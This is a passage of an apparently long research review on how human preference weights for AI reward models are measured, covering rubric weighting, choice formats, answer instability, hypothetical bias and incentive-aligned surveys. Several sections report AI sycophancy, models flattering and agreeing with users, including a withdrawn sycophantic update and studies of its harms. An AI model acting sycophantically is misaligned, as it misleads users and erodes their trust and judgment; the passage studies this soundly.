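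Rubrics are more prone to this problem because each item often gets its points separately and nothing limits the total for a theme. Under Gunjal and colleagues' weights, one Essential criterion about accuracy is worth 1.0, while five Optional criteria about tone are worth 0.3 each, or 1.5 together. A warm, polite answer that gets the key fact wrong could therefore outscore a curt, correct one. Answers that meet one criterion about tone will often meet the others, so the five behave much like a single criterion worth 1.5. Rubric writers can avoid this by setting a weight for each theme first and then dividing it among the theme's items.

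Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that researchers have inferred individual biases from group averages, which tend towards equal weights anyway and may not describe anyone in the group. This is good reason to doubt that every respondent makes the same mistake, but a developer who plans to use the average still has reason to worry about bias in it.

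The number-of-levels effect inflates the relative importance of attributes with more levels. It arises partly because random errors tend to produce a wider gap between the highest and lowest part-worths when an attribute has more levels. Suppose nobody cares about an attribute, and the estimate for each level has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected gap is 0.11 with two levels and 0.21 with four. Giving every attribute the same number of levels removes most of the difference.

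### Choosing, matching and decoys

People also give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they answer some other kinds of question. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic demonstrated this in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). In one problem, a road-safety programme would reduce annual casualties to 500 for $55 million, and another would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the two, 67% picked the safer programme. Others saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally good, a task called matching. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the safer programme.

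This is the prominence effect, and it probably occurs because "it saves more lives" is an easy way to settle a choice, while matching forces people to work out an exchange rate. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the finding to other kinds of question. People most often favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one. They did so least often when they matched options or named an equivalent amount of money, and rating scales came in between.

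For AI answers, a matching question might be how many extra words of useful content would make up for missing sources. The pooled part-worths from the sourcing survey imply about 370 words. If sourcing is the more prominent attribute, people who fill in the number themselves should give a lower figure. It isn't obvious which number belongs in a reward model. Choosing is closer to how labellers judge answers today, but the weights act as exchange rates in training, and people answer a matching question by giving an exchange rate.

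How a question is put may change how people combine attributes, not just how they weight them. In three experiments with gambles, Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that people ranked the gambles differently when they rated their attractiveness than when they named a buying price, but the differences did not match those predicted by Tversky and colleagues' theory. They argue that people combine the attributes by a different process in each task. If so, a weighted sum that fits one kind of answer may be the wrong formula for another, whatever its weights.

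The other options on the screen can also affect what people choose. Simonson and Tversky (1992) offered people $6 or an elegant Cross pen, and 36% took the pen. When the offer also included a clearly less attractive pen as a decoy, 46% took the Cross pen. The logit formula can't reproduce this attraction effect, because in that formula an extra option can only reduce the shares of the others. A survey of AI answers could create the same effect by accident if it showed a well-sourced answer, a longer unsourced one, and a poor imitation of the first.

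Simonson and Tversky also proposed that people choose an option more often when it is in the middle of the set. If a survey showed answers of 50, 200 and 400 words side by side, a peak in preference at 200 might only reflect people avoiding extremes. Showing two answers at a time removes decoys and middle options from the screen, although people may still remember the lengths they saw earlier. A second version of the survey with 200, 400 and 800 words would test whether the peak moves to 400.

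### Ratings and choices between AI answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared two of these formats on AI answers. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as a third option. They then converted the ratings into choices by treating the higher-rated answer as the preferred one. Across 500 pairs that people judged, the two formats agreed only 40.6% of the time.

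Most of the mismatch between ratings and choices could be ordinary disagreement between people. In 45% of the pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The two formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner. But people also disagree with each other when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, gave half credit when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7% agreement. Scoring the ratings against the choices in the same way gives 63.1%.

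Their next experiment is better evidence that the format matters. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt. Human judges compared these picks with a reference model's answers. When the judges chose between answers, the choice-trained model looked clearly better. Its picks won 45.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the ratings-trained model's picks and 33.9% for an answer picked at random. When the judges gave ratings instead, the two models looked about equal, with the choice-trained model improving on a random answer by only 4.3 percentage points and the ratings-trained model by 5.0.

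It is less clear which attributes the format affects. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people reward dense answers when rating and accuracy when choosing. But in an example they discuss at length, the people choosing favoured the denser answer and the people rating penalised it. A few such cases aren't enough to establish how the weights differ.

Ratings and choices can also agree. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), people gave higher ratings to answers from a model prompted to consider what users imply as well as what they say. When new participants chose between the two kinds of answer, they picked the higher-rated one in 196 of 290 cases. But the researchers selected these pairs after seeing the ratings, so the result doesn't show how often the two formats would agree in general.

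The choice of format may matter more when a language model does the judging. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave lower-quality answers distracting features that the judge model favored. This flipped about 35% of its pairwise preferences but only 9% of the preferences implied by its absolute scores. A conjoint survey with simulated respondents would have to use the pairwise format, which is the more vulnerable one.

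### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try to use the influence of the question, which most researchers treat as a nuisance. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training procedure that uses a reward model.) Their participants learned a game in which a delivery van loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then watched pairs of short paths and said which they preferred. The researchers knew the true reward because they had taught everyone the scoring, which is impossible in a survey about AI answers.

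Even with the scoring fixed, people can sensibly compare unfinished paths in two ways. They can favour the path with more points so far, or the path with better decisions, measured by how little it falls short of the best possible play. If a van picks up a coin while driving away from its destination, its path may be preferred under the first rule but not the second. A learning algorithm that assumes one rule will misinterpret the choices of people who use the other.

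Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to get people to choose by a particular rule. They showed people each path's points or its shortfall, trained them to calculate the relevant quantity, or only changed the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" For the points rule it became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for the decisions rule "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule, first in a control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

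| Intervention | People per group | Match with points rule | Match with decisions rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| New question only | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The two small declines in the last column were not statistically significant, but all the increases were. However, the significance tests are based on the number of choices rather than the number of people, and each group had nine or ten people, so a few unusual participants could have a large effect. In another version of the game with random teleportation, changing the question had no significant effect on how often choices matched the target rule. One question moved people towards a rule it wasn't meant to promote.

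The researchers also learned rewards from the choices, as weighted sums of features like those in a decomposed reward model, and tested whether these rewards led to near-optimal driving. Displaying the figures helped under both rules, and so did changing the question in the original game. Training helped in three of its four tests. Training people on the points rule in the original game gave worse results than no training, even though they followed the rule well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering the reward from that kind of choice.

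Their case for influencing people is that a learning algorithm must always assume some rule connecting what people want with what they choose. Researchers normally try to make the rule more realistic, but a gap will remain, and the most realistic rule may be hard to compute with. Changing the interface can close the gap by bringing people's choices closer to the rule. They argue that this changes how people express their wishes but not the wishes themselves. Interfaces influence answers anyway, so it is better to choose the influence deliberately.

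This is persuasive for the van, whose true reward everyone knew. A conjoint researcher could similarly train respondents to consider every attribute and add up the pros and cons, as the logit model assumes. But as with instructions to focus on one attribute, the training might change people's priorities instead of revealing them. In the study's training condition, the researchers also replaced the neutral question with a request to pick the path with the "highest score so far", or the equivalent for the other rule. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's agreement that the path with more points was better averaged 4.2, compared with 6.3 for the decisions rule. They still followed both rules about equally well, so people will apply a rule even when they don't fully agree with it.

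Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between their rules mostly disappears when a language model gives a single answer. They expect their approach to be more useful for tasks with many steps.

### Asking the same question twice

People don't always repeat their choices, even when the wording stays the same. The closest evidence to a conjoint survey comes from *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), in which people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed on eight attributes, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

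On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when one patient was better on seven of the eight attributes, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly divided. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared AI answers to their own ChatGPT queries, then repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their preference 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", but only 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With only 29 cases, the 59% rate is hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers therefore tested their reward model, a weighted sum of 12 features,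 only on the clear preferences. Leaving out close calls makes sense when measuring accuracy, but it is a drawback when estimating weights, because close calls are often the pairs in which each answer is better on different attributes.

Repeated pairs also help separate noise from disagreement between people. If everyone in the sourcing survey had the same part-worth for sourcing, 61% would make the same choice twice, whereas everyone would do so if 73% always wanted sources and the rest never did.

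If people accidentally reverse 20% of their choices, regardless of the pair, every average marginal component effect (AMCE) shrinks to 60% of its true size. The 22.6 points for sourcing would then represent a true effect of about 38 points. The ratios between effects would not change, since all of them shrink equally. But Keswani and colleagues found more reversals on harder pairs, so a single correction factor is only an approximation.

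Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate set of weights to each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the fitted models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Sixty choices are few for estimating eight weights, so the fitted weights would have varied somewhat even if people's priorities had stayed fixed. Some participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on, and their choices alone don't show why. Keswani and colleagues point out that it could be fatigue, in which case the earlier weights are better, or people working out what they really think, in which case the later ones are.

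### Measurement error or made-up preferences?

These findings could mean that people have true weights but report them with random error, in which case unstable answers are a reason to recruit more respondents. They could also mean that people often have no weights until someone asks, and then put a preference together from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the second explanation fits much of the feedback that developers now treat as human values.

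In the PRISM data, one person rated the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the model offers help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of identical or very similar items rated by the same person, 20% had scores that differed by at least 15 points. In a second data set, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request. The wordings weren't quite equivalent, though, since the first mentioned a rapid increase in reactivity and the second mentioned maximum power output, which sounds more benign.

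Random error would explain most of this if it cancelled out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, whatever their views. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from.

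Pooled answers can be very stable even when individuals' answers are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in AI answers, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The reliability of the estimates was 0.975 when the ads had labels and 0.966 when they didn't. This supports the idea that answers reflect a shared preference plus error, but only for that questionnaire. Both halves came from the same question in the same format, so any bias the question or format caused would appear in both.

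The error account therefore works reasonably well only while the question stays the same. Ten times as many respondents would cut random error by about two-thirds, but tone would still gain weight from being split into four items, and the most prominent attribute would still gain weight from the choice format. Standard errors from a single questionnaire don't include this uncertainty. To measure it, a researcher could randomly assign people to versions with different ranges, groupings of attributes and kinds of question. If sourcing came out at 2.5 times the value of length in one version and 4 times in another, the developer would have to treat that whole range as plausible, however narrow the interval around each estimate.

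## Do weights from hypothetical choices hold when the choice is real?

Even if every version of a questionnaire gave the same weights, people might choose differently once they had to live with the result. Economists call this difference hypothetical bias. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, collected 57 studies that tested for it by comparing hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. In the second part of their review, they define the bias as a deviation in any measure that arises because people chose in a hypothetical setting instead of a more realistic one. The measure can be a price, a market share or the ratio between two part-worths, and the deviation can go in either direction.

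In most of the comparisons, the "more realistic" choices were made in experiments and had some consequences, such as having to buy a product with money the researchers had provided. Only seven comparisons used real-life choices that researchers observed without influencing them.

### Why people choose differently

The simplest explanation is that a bad choice in a survey has no consequences for the respondent. Respondents who pick an expensive product keep their money, so they have little reason to consider their budget or study the options closely. They may also answer strategically. Someone who opposes a new toll road might pick the free route every time in a survey, then use the toll road once it opens.

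People also like to look good, both to researchers and to themselves. In an experiment that Haghani and colleagues describe, Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter compared hypothetical choices with real payments. People overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign, but their answers about a voucher, which has no moral dimension, showed no significant bias.

Even honest, attentive respondents can fail to predict how they will react to something unfamiliar. Kang and Camerer found that people would pay more to avoid eating an unpleasant food when they really faced eating it than when they only imagined it. Psychologists call this the hot-cold empathy gap, in which calm people underestimate how strongly they will feel later.

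These causes needn't affect every attribute equally. Aoki and colleagues gave people information about food products and compared hypothetical choices with choices of food they had to buy and eat. Information about taste mattered more when the choice was real, and information about health risks mattered more when it was hypothetical. Similarly, respondents comparing AI answers might give too much weight to sources, which they approve of, and too little to a tone they would have to put up with every day.

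### Prices, purchases and ratios

The most worrying figures come from contingent valuation, in which people state directly how much they would pay for something. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Saghera and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 50 papers with 159 comparisons between stated and actual willingness to pay. The stated amounts averaged 3.2 times the actual ones, with ratios ranging from 0.7 to 11.8. The pooled ratio in the paper's meta-analysis was lower, at 1.79. The surveys of stated and actual payments also differed in other ways, so some of the gap may not come from the payments being hypothetical.

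Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average bias of 21% across methods. Indirect methods, which include conjoint analysis, overstated willingness to pay more than direct questions did, even though conjoint surveys don't ask people to name an amount. The results of the choice experiments that Haghani and colleagues reviewed depended heavily on the field.

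| Field | Studies | Usual benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 15 | Real donations | Mixed |
| Consumer goods | 18 | Real purchases in an experiment | 11 found strong evidence of bias |
| Health | 10 | Actual health choices | 7 found little or no bias |
| Transport | 14 | Travel records, surveys of real trips, experiments | Only 2 found no significant bias |

The good record in health may owe something to the design of the studies. All ten compared the survey choices and real choices of the same people, who may have tried to be consistent. (Schmidt and Bijmolt found the opposite pattern for consumer goods, where studies of this kind showed more bias.)

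Reward weights depend on how people trade one attribute for another. Many studies found that people overstated their willingness to buy at all, but found no such bias in these trade-offs. For example, Lusk and Schroeder found that hypothetical choices exaggerated how often people would buy a beef steak, but found no significant bias in what they would pay for a change in its attributes. Alfnes and colleagues found the same pattern for salmon.

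A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the utility of buying a product is $c + V$, where $V$ is the sum of its part-worths and $c$ is a constant for buying anything at all. Buying nothing has a utility of zero, so the logit formula gives

$$P(\text{buy}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c+V)}}.$$

If $V$ is 1 and $c$ is −2, 27% of people buy. If survey respondents forget that money is tight and $c$ rises to 0, 73% say they would buy, which makes demand look almost three times as high as it is. But the part-worths stay the same, because $c$ is the same for every product and cancels out when people choose between two of them.

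Ratios also cancel out differences in random error between hypothetical and real choices, which researchers in several fields have found. Mark and Swait found that physicians' hypothetical and actual choices in prescribing alcoholism medication gave the same part-worths apart from a common factor.

This is encouraging for reward weights, which have no price and depend mainly on ratios. But hypothetical choices can bias ratios too. Transport researchers usually measure the value of time, which is a ratio between the part-worths of time and money, and most of them find it biased. Krčál and colleagues had people choose how much to pay to avoid waiting, and varied only whether the waits and payments were real. The hypothetical value of time was 70% of the real one.

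The two transport studies that found no significant bias had no price attribute, but they are only weak evidence that money causes the bias. Both were by Haghani and Sarvi and examined the routes people take when they evacuate a building or other space on foot. The second study reused data from the first, so together they amount to roughly one piece of evidence. Even without a price attribute, the researchers suspected that showing scenes as pictures had exaggerated some attributes.

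A bias that affects only one attribute would distort the weights with or without a price. In the sourcing survey, the part-worths were 0.99 for sources and 0.41 for length. Suppose people who had to use the answers would have a part-worth of only 0.60 for sources, and the rest of the 0.99 came from respondents wanting to seem careful. In the survey's weights, sources would be worth 2.5 times as much as the extra length, when the true figure is 1.5.

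### Predicting who will say no

Another way to test a conjoint survey is to predict what each person will do, then check. Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, found 14 studies that did this for choices about health and pooled the results of ten. The models correctly predicted acceptance for 89% of the people who accepted what was on offer (sensitivity), but correctly predicted refusal for only 52% of those who declined (specificity).

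Suppose a clinic offers a vaccine to 1,000 people, and 300 accept. At these rates, the model would correctly identify 267 of the 300. It would also wrongly predict that 336 of the 700 who declined would accept. It would therefore predict 603 acceptances, about twice the real number, and more than half of those predictions would be wrong.

The pooled specificity is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 32% to 72%, and the individual studies varied widely. Still, the result fits the steak and salmon studies, because it is easy to say yes when the answer has no consequences. A survey that asks people to pick between two AI answers avoids the problem because nobody can decline. The low specificity would matter if a developer wanted to know whether people would use an assistant at all, or whether they would prefer no answer to a doubtful one.

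### Swiss votes on citizenship

Wrong weights can still predict a choice correctly, so to check the weights, researchers need real choices in which they know exactly what people saw. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) found such choices in Switzerland, where some municipalities held secret ballots on individual immigrants' citizenship applications until 2003. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's sex, age, education, country of origin, years in Switzerland, language skills and integration.

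Country of origin had by far the largest effect on the votes. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia had a rejection rate 15 to 19 percentage points higher than similar applicants from the Netherlands. High education lowered the rejection rate by about 3 points, and sex, age and years in Switzerland made almost no difference.

In 2014, Hainmueller and colleagues showed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities invented applicants described by the same seven attributes. Each person completed ten tasks in one of five formats. The formats described applicants in either a short paragraph (a vignette) or a conjoint table, and showed them either one at a time or in pairs. In four formats people accepted or rejected each applicant, and in the fifth they had to pick one of two. The researchers also tried the fifth format on students and staff at a university in Zurich.

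The table compares the 21 effects estimated from each survey with those in the real votes. The correlation is between the actual applicants' rejection rates as predicted from the survey and as predicted from the real votes.

| Format | Average error | Largest error | Correlation | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 points | 9 points | 0.75 | 56% |
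| Two applicants, table, forced choice | 4 points | 21 points | 0.58 | Not possible |
| Two applicants, paragraphs | 3 points | 15 points | 0.49 | 63% |
| One applicant, table | 5 points | 19 points | 0.49 | 70% |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 0.44 | 72% |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 points | 28 points | 0.23 | Not possible |

The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflet, but its correlation was the lowest in the main sample. It also missed most of the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslavian applicants. Hainmueller and colleagues think seeing two applicants made people pay more attention. Respondents who saw pairs spent about 60% more time on the tasks, and fewer of them accepted every applicant.

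This is the best evidence that conjoint weights can hold for real choices, especially since the topic was sensitive and the votes and the survey were more than ten years apart. But the average error of 2 points, though small compared with the effect of origin, is nearly as large as the effect of education. A survey this accurate could therefore identify the dominant attribute and still get the ratio between two minor ones badly wrong.

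Even in the best format, respondents gave more credit for long residence and perfect German than voters had in the ballots. Perhaps they wanted to look fair by relying on reasons that are easier to defend than nationality, but they still penalised Turkish applicants about as much as the voters had.

Forced choices between two options are standard for AI answers, but in this study they did worse than separate verdicts on the same pairs, mostly because the forced-choice survey overstated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points. A survey of AI answers could show two answers side by side and ask whether each is good enough, as well as which is better. The absolute acceptance rates would still be unreliable, because even the best format predicted that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, when they had rejected 37%.

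Who was surveyed mattered more than the survey format. The university sample showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslavian applicants, so anyone relying on it would have missed the main finding. A developer who surveys whoever is easiest to recruit could misjudge an assistant's users in the same way.

### Making the choices count

The most direct remedy is incentive alignment, which gives respondents a reason to choose what they really want. In the simplest version, the researcher announces that one of each person's choices, picked at random afterwards, will become real. If that choice was the steak at a given price, the person has to buy it. Since any choice could be picked, respondents have an incentive to take all of them seriously.

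Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned Conjoint Analysis*, tested this with snacks. They used each person's survey choices to predict a later choice, and counted the prediction as successful if the person chose one of the model's two highest-ranked options. The success rate was 36% with incentives and 16% without.

The usual gain from incentives is smaller. Schramm (2025), in *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, combined 134 results from 34 articles, covering 12,980 people, and found that incentives raised the share of correct predictions by 12%. The gain was larger for services and durable goods, and when respondents had a better chance of receiving what they chose. Wlömert and Eggers, in *Predicting new service adoption with conjoint analysis* (2016), surveyed people about a new music streaming service and contacted them again five months after its launch. Incentives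 improved the predictions of who had adopted it. Asking people after each choice whether they would really take the option they had picked also improved the predictions, and was cheaper.

Researchers can carry out a randomly selected choice for real only if they can supply every option in the survey. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) introduced a method that needs only one real product. The researcher uses a person's choices to estimate what they would pay for that product, then draws a price at random. If the price is below the estimate, the person buys at that price. Misleading answers can only lead to a bad purchase or a missed bargain, so honesty is the best strategy. In a test with iPod packages, the method produced substantially better predictions than a standard conjoint survey.

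When several real versions exist, researchers don't need a price. *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* proposes ranking those versions by the person's estimated part-worths and giving them the top-ranked one. This method also predicted choices substantially better than hypothetical surveys did. Schramm found that indirect procedures did not reduce the benefit of incentives. That is useful for AI because nobody could supply every combination of attributes.

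Incentives make people care about the result, but they don't make the task easier. In another experiment from the review by Haghani and colleagues, Luchini and Watson told people what each option was worth to them, so each choice had a correct answer. People still didn't reliably choose the most valuable options, and paying them according to their choices didn't help.

### Warnings and certainty questions

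Many researchers can't attach real consequences to survey choices, so they try to reduce hypothetical bias by warning respondents about it. A cheap talk script describes the bias before the survey begins, explains why it might occur, and asks people to choose as they would in real life. Haghani and colleagues find that this is the most common remedy in choice experiments and that it usually lowers willingness to pay.

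A lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, though. In about half of the studies of remedies, researchers had no real choices to compare with and assumed that a reduction was an improvement. Where answers were compared with real behaviour, cheap talk reduced the bias in one food study without removing it, and in a study of apples the reductions were insignificant for most attributes. Tilley and colleagues tested a different remedy, giving people extra time to think, in a study of cash payments meant to improve hygiene. People with more time said they would accept smaller payments, but the real programme showed that both groups had asked for too little, so the extra time had made the answers less accurate.

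A cheap talk script also has to warn about a specific bias. In a survey with prices, it can say that people claim they would pay more than they really do. A survey of AI answers has no price, and nobody yet knows which attributes its respondents overvalue, so telling them they probably exaggerate the importance of sources might create the opposite error. Cheap talk can also change the ratios between attribute weights. In a study of medical treatments, it lowered willingness to pay by different amounts for different attributes.

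In a certainty correction, respondents say how sure they are after each choice, and the analyst gives less weight to unsure choices or recodes them as choices of the status quo. This can work well for donations. Champ and colleagues found that hypothetical donors greatly outnumbered or outspent real ones overall, but the gap was no longer significant among people who were very certain. Results in choice experiments are mixed. One study of flood protection found that the correction raised willingness to pay, although the researchers expected hypothetical bias to have inflated it already. Beck and colleagues found that a badly chosen correction can make the bias worse.

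A choice between two AI answers has no status quo option, so the analyst could only drop or downweight the unsure choices. Doing so would lose many of the close calls that the ratios depend on.

Two less common remedies look better suited to AI answers. One is to ask what other people would choose, which removes the temptation to look good. In a study that Haghani and colleagues cite, willingness to pay estimated this way was as low as 60% of the figure from direct questions. The other is to base each person's options on something they have experienced. Chiu and Guevara did this with commuters by making the option each person used slightly worse or the alternatives slightly better. An ordinary survey undervalued travel time, while theirs gave values statistically indistinguishable from those in real choices. For AI, the researcher could start with a question the respondent recently asked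 and the answer they received, then vary that answer's sources, length and tone.

### Raters don't live with the answer

A labeller who compares two answers about chest pain isn't choosing advice for their own chest pain. They never find out if the answer they chose is wrong, and if it is condescending, they only have to read it once. All the causes of hypothetical bias can therefore affect the data that developers already use for reward models, as well as conjoint surveys. At best, a conjoint survey would have the same problem as existing methods.

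Ratings from real users only partly solve the problem of hypothetical choices, because users usually rate an answer before they know how well it served them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update that had made a model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. The company attributed this partly to giving too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. Those ratings were hardly hypothetical choices, since they came from people using the model for their own purposes.

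Other harms appear later still, or affect someone else. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in three experiments with 2,405 people that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship. A rating at the end of the conversation would not include the harm to the other person.

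Even when people work with an assistant, the task may give them little reason to value accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave people one of four versions of the same model, which differed only in their instructions. The version told to put accuracy before agreement was best at keeping correct answers when challenged, but people found it less respectful and less satisfying. Among participants who were improving practice emails, those using this version produced final drafts no better or worse than the others did, so the extra accuracy brought them no visible benefit.

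Some evidence suggests that ratings and later demand agree, at least in direction. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who used a model more sycophantic than the baseline rated it slightly less useful, by 0.07 points, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want that style for a future task. They also rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than the older GPT-4o and wanted it more often. But ratings and demand can agree on which model is better without implying the same weights for particular attributes.

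### An experiment with incentivised ratings

*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, an experiment registered by Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), comes closest to applying incentive alignment to AI answers. They planned to ask 800 American adults 40 multiple-choice questions. On 30 of the questions, each person would give an answer, see an AI's answer, estimate how likely the AI's answer was to be correct, and rate it from zero to five stars. They scheduled the experiment for May 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early December.

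The incentive comes from hiring research, where employers rate invented résumés knowing that researchers will use the ratings to match employers with real candidates. Here, participants rate each answer by what they would like from an AI assistant, and they must pass a check that they understand how their ratings affect the AI's answers. They also earn bonuses for accuracy on the questions.

The design resembles a small conjoint survey with two attributes, whether the AI is correct and whether it agrees with the participant. The survey software varies both at random. When a participant gets a question right, the AI agrees 75% of the time. When a participant gets one wrong, the AI agrees 45% of the time in one group and 25% in another, while its overall accuracy stays about the same. The wording comes from ten templates, so it doesn't vary systematically with correctness or agreement. Comparing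 the AI's wrong answers that match the participant's with those that don't shows how much people value agreement for its own sake.

Half of the participants learn the correct answer before they rate the AI, and the other half only afterwards. Caprini and colleagues treat the first group's ratings as people's preferences, and the second group's as a model of how annotators work today. If accuracy counts for much more in the first group, its low weight in ordinary ratings comes mainly from people not noticing errors. If agreement still raises the ratings of answers that people know are wrong, they do like being agreed with.

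The experiment also varies whether the questions concern English and maths or political and social facts, where agreement may feel more important. It can't measure hypothetical bias, because every participant has incentives. Measuring it would require a comparison group who rate the same answers without incentives.

### What a consequential survey of assistants would need

After a full conjoint survey, a researcher could give each person the assistant that their choices imply. Naveed and Fain's four versions show that a developer can produce assistants with different manners by changing the instructions, without training new models. The researcher could build eight that differ in whether they cite sources, how long their answers are and how warm they sound, then use each person's estimated part-worths to decide which one they use for the next two weeks. An assistant costs little to supply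 compared with a music player, so everyone could receive one, which should help if Schramm is right that higher odds of a payout strengthen the effect.

The survey could include answers with factual errors without giving anyone an error-prone assistant, because the researcher only has to hand out versions that exist and are safe. But if the eight assistants are equally accurate, a person's choices about accuracy don't affect which one they get, so the incentive doesn't apply to that attribute. The researcher would need assistants that differ in accuracy within a safe range, for tasks where mistakes do little harm.

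People would also have to use the assistant for something that matters to them, or for tasks that pay a bonus for correct work. If they could switch to another chatbot at any time, a bad choice would hardly affect them. The assistants would also have to have the attributes the survey described. An instruction to be brief may also make a model leave out sources, so the researcher would need to measure the attributes in the answers people receive.

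To find out whether real consequences changed the weights, the researcher should give a random half of the respondents the same survey but no assistant. The comparison has to use ratios of weights, since incentives may also make people more consistent. If sources were weighted 2.5 times as heavily as length in the hypothetical group and 1.5 times as heavily in the group receiving an assistant, the researcher would need about 2,100 sourcing pairs and 2,100 length pairs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At eight pairs per person, this would require a little over 1,000 people in total, and more after accounting for correlation among each person's choices.

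A two-week trial may be too short for tastes to settle. Araña and León compared market shares predicted from a conjoint survey with real ones and found the predictions very accurate at first but less so as the market changed. A follow-up survey after the trial would show whether people who had used a warm, wordy assistant still wanted one.

A developer could give survey choices a different kind of consequence by promising to use the results in training. Vossler and colleagues found that people can answer truthfully about public goods, even when they don't pay directly, if they believe their answers have a real chance of influencing policy. This approach suits reward weights, which affect everyone who uses the model. But the promise also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Someone who finds AI answers a little too long could choose the shorter one every time, whatever else it lacked, hoping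 to pull the average down.

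## Do the priorities people state match what they reward in AI answers?

Giving people an assistant for two weeks to find out what they want is expensive, but asking them to rate the importance of accuracy, length and tone takes only a minute. If those ratings matched the weights behind people's judgments, a developer could skip the conjoint survey. Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about how well people know what drives their own judgments, and researchers have recently begun to test this on AI answers.

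### How well people know their own weights

The pessimistic view comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found in 1977 that people could not accurately report what had influenced their opinion of a film or their choice of socks (recounted in Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024, *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*). Their explanation, quoted in *The limits of introspection*, is that people guess at the causes of their judgments rather than observing them, using general theories about what would plausibly cause such a response. The guess is right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. On this view, someone who rejects an AI answer for a glaring factual error should report that correctly. Someone who prefers an answer because it is 20 words longer may not, since few people think of that as a reason.

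Other early studies measured the gap. People judged a long series of cases and then stated how much weight they had given each piece of information. Researchers compared these stated weights with the weights they estimated from the judgments by regression. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971 and found that the two sets of weights matched only in part.

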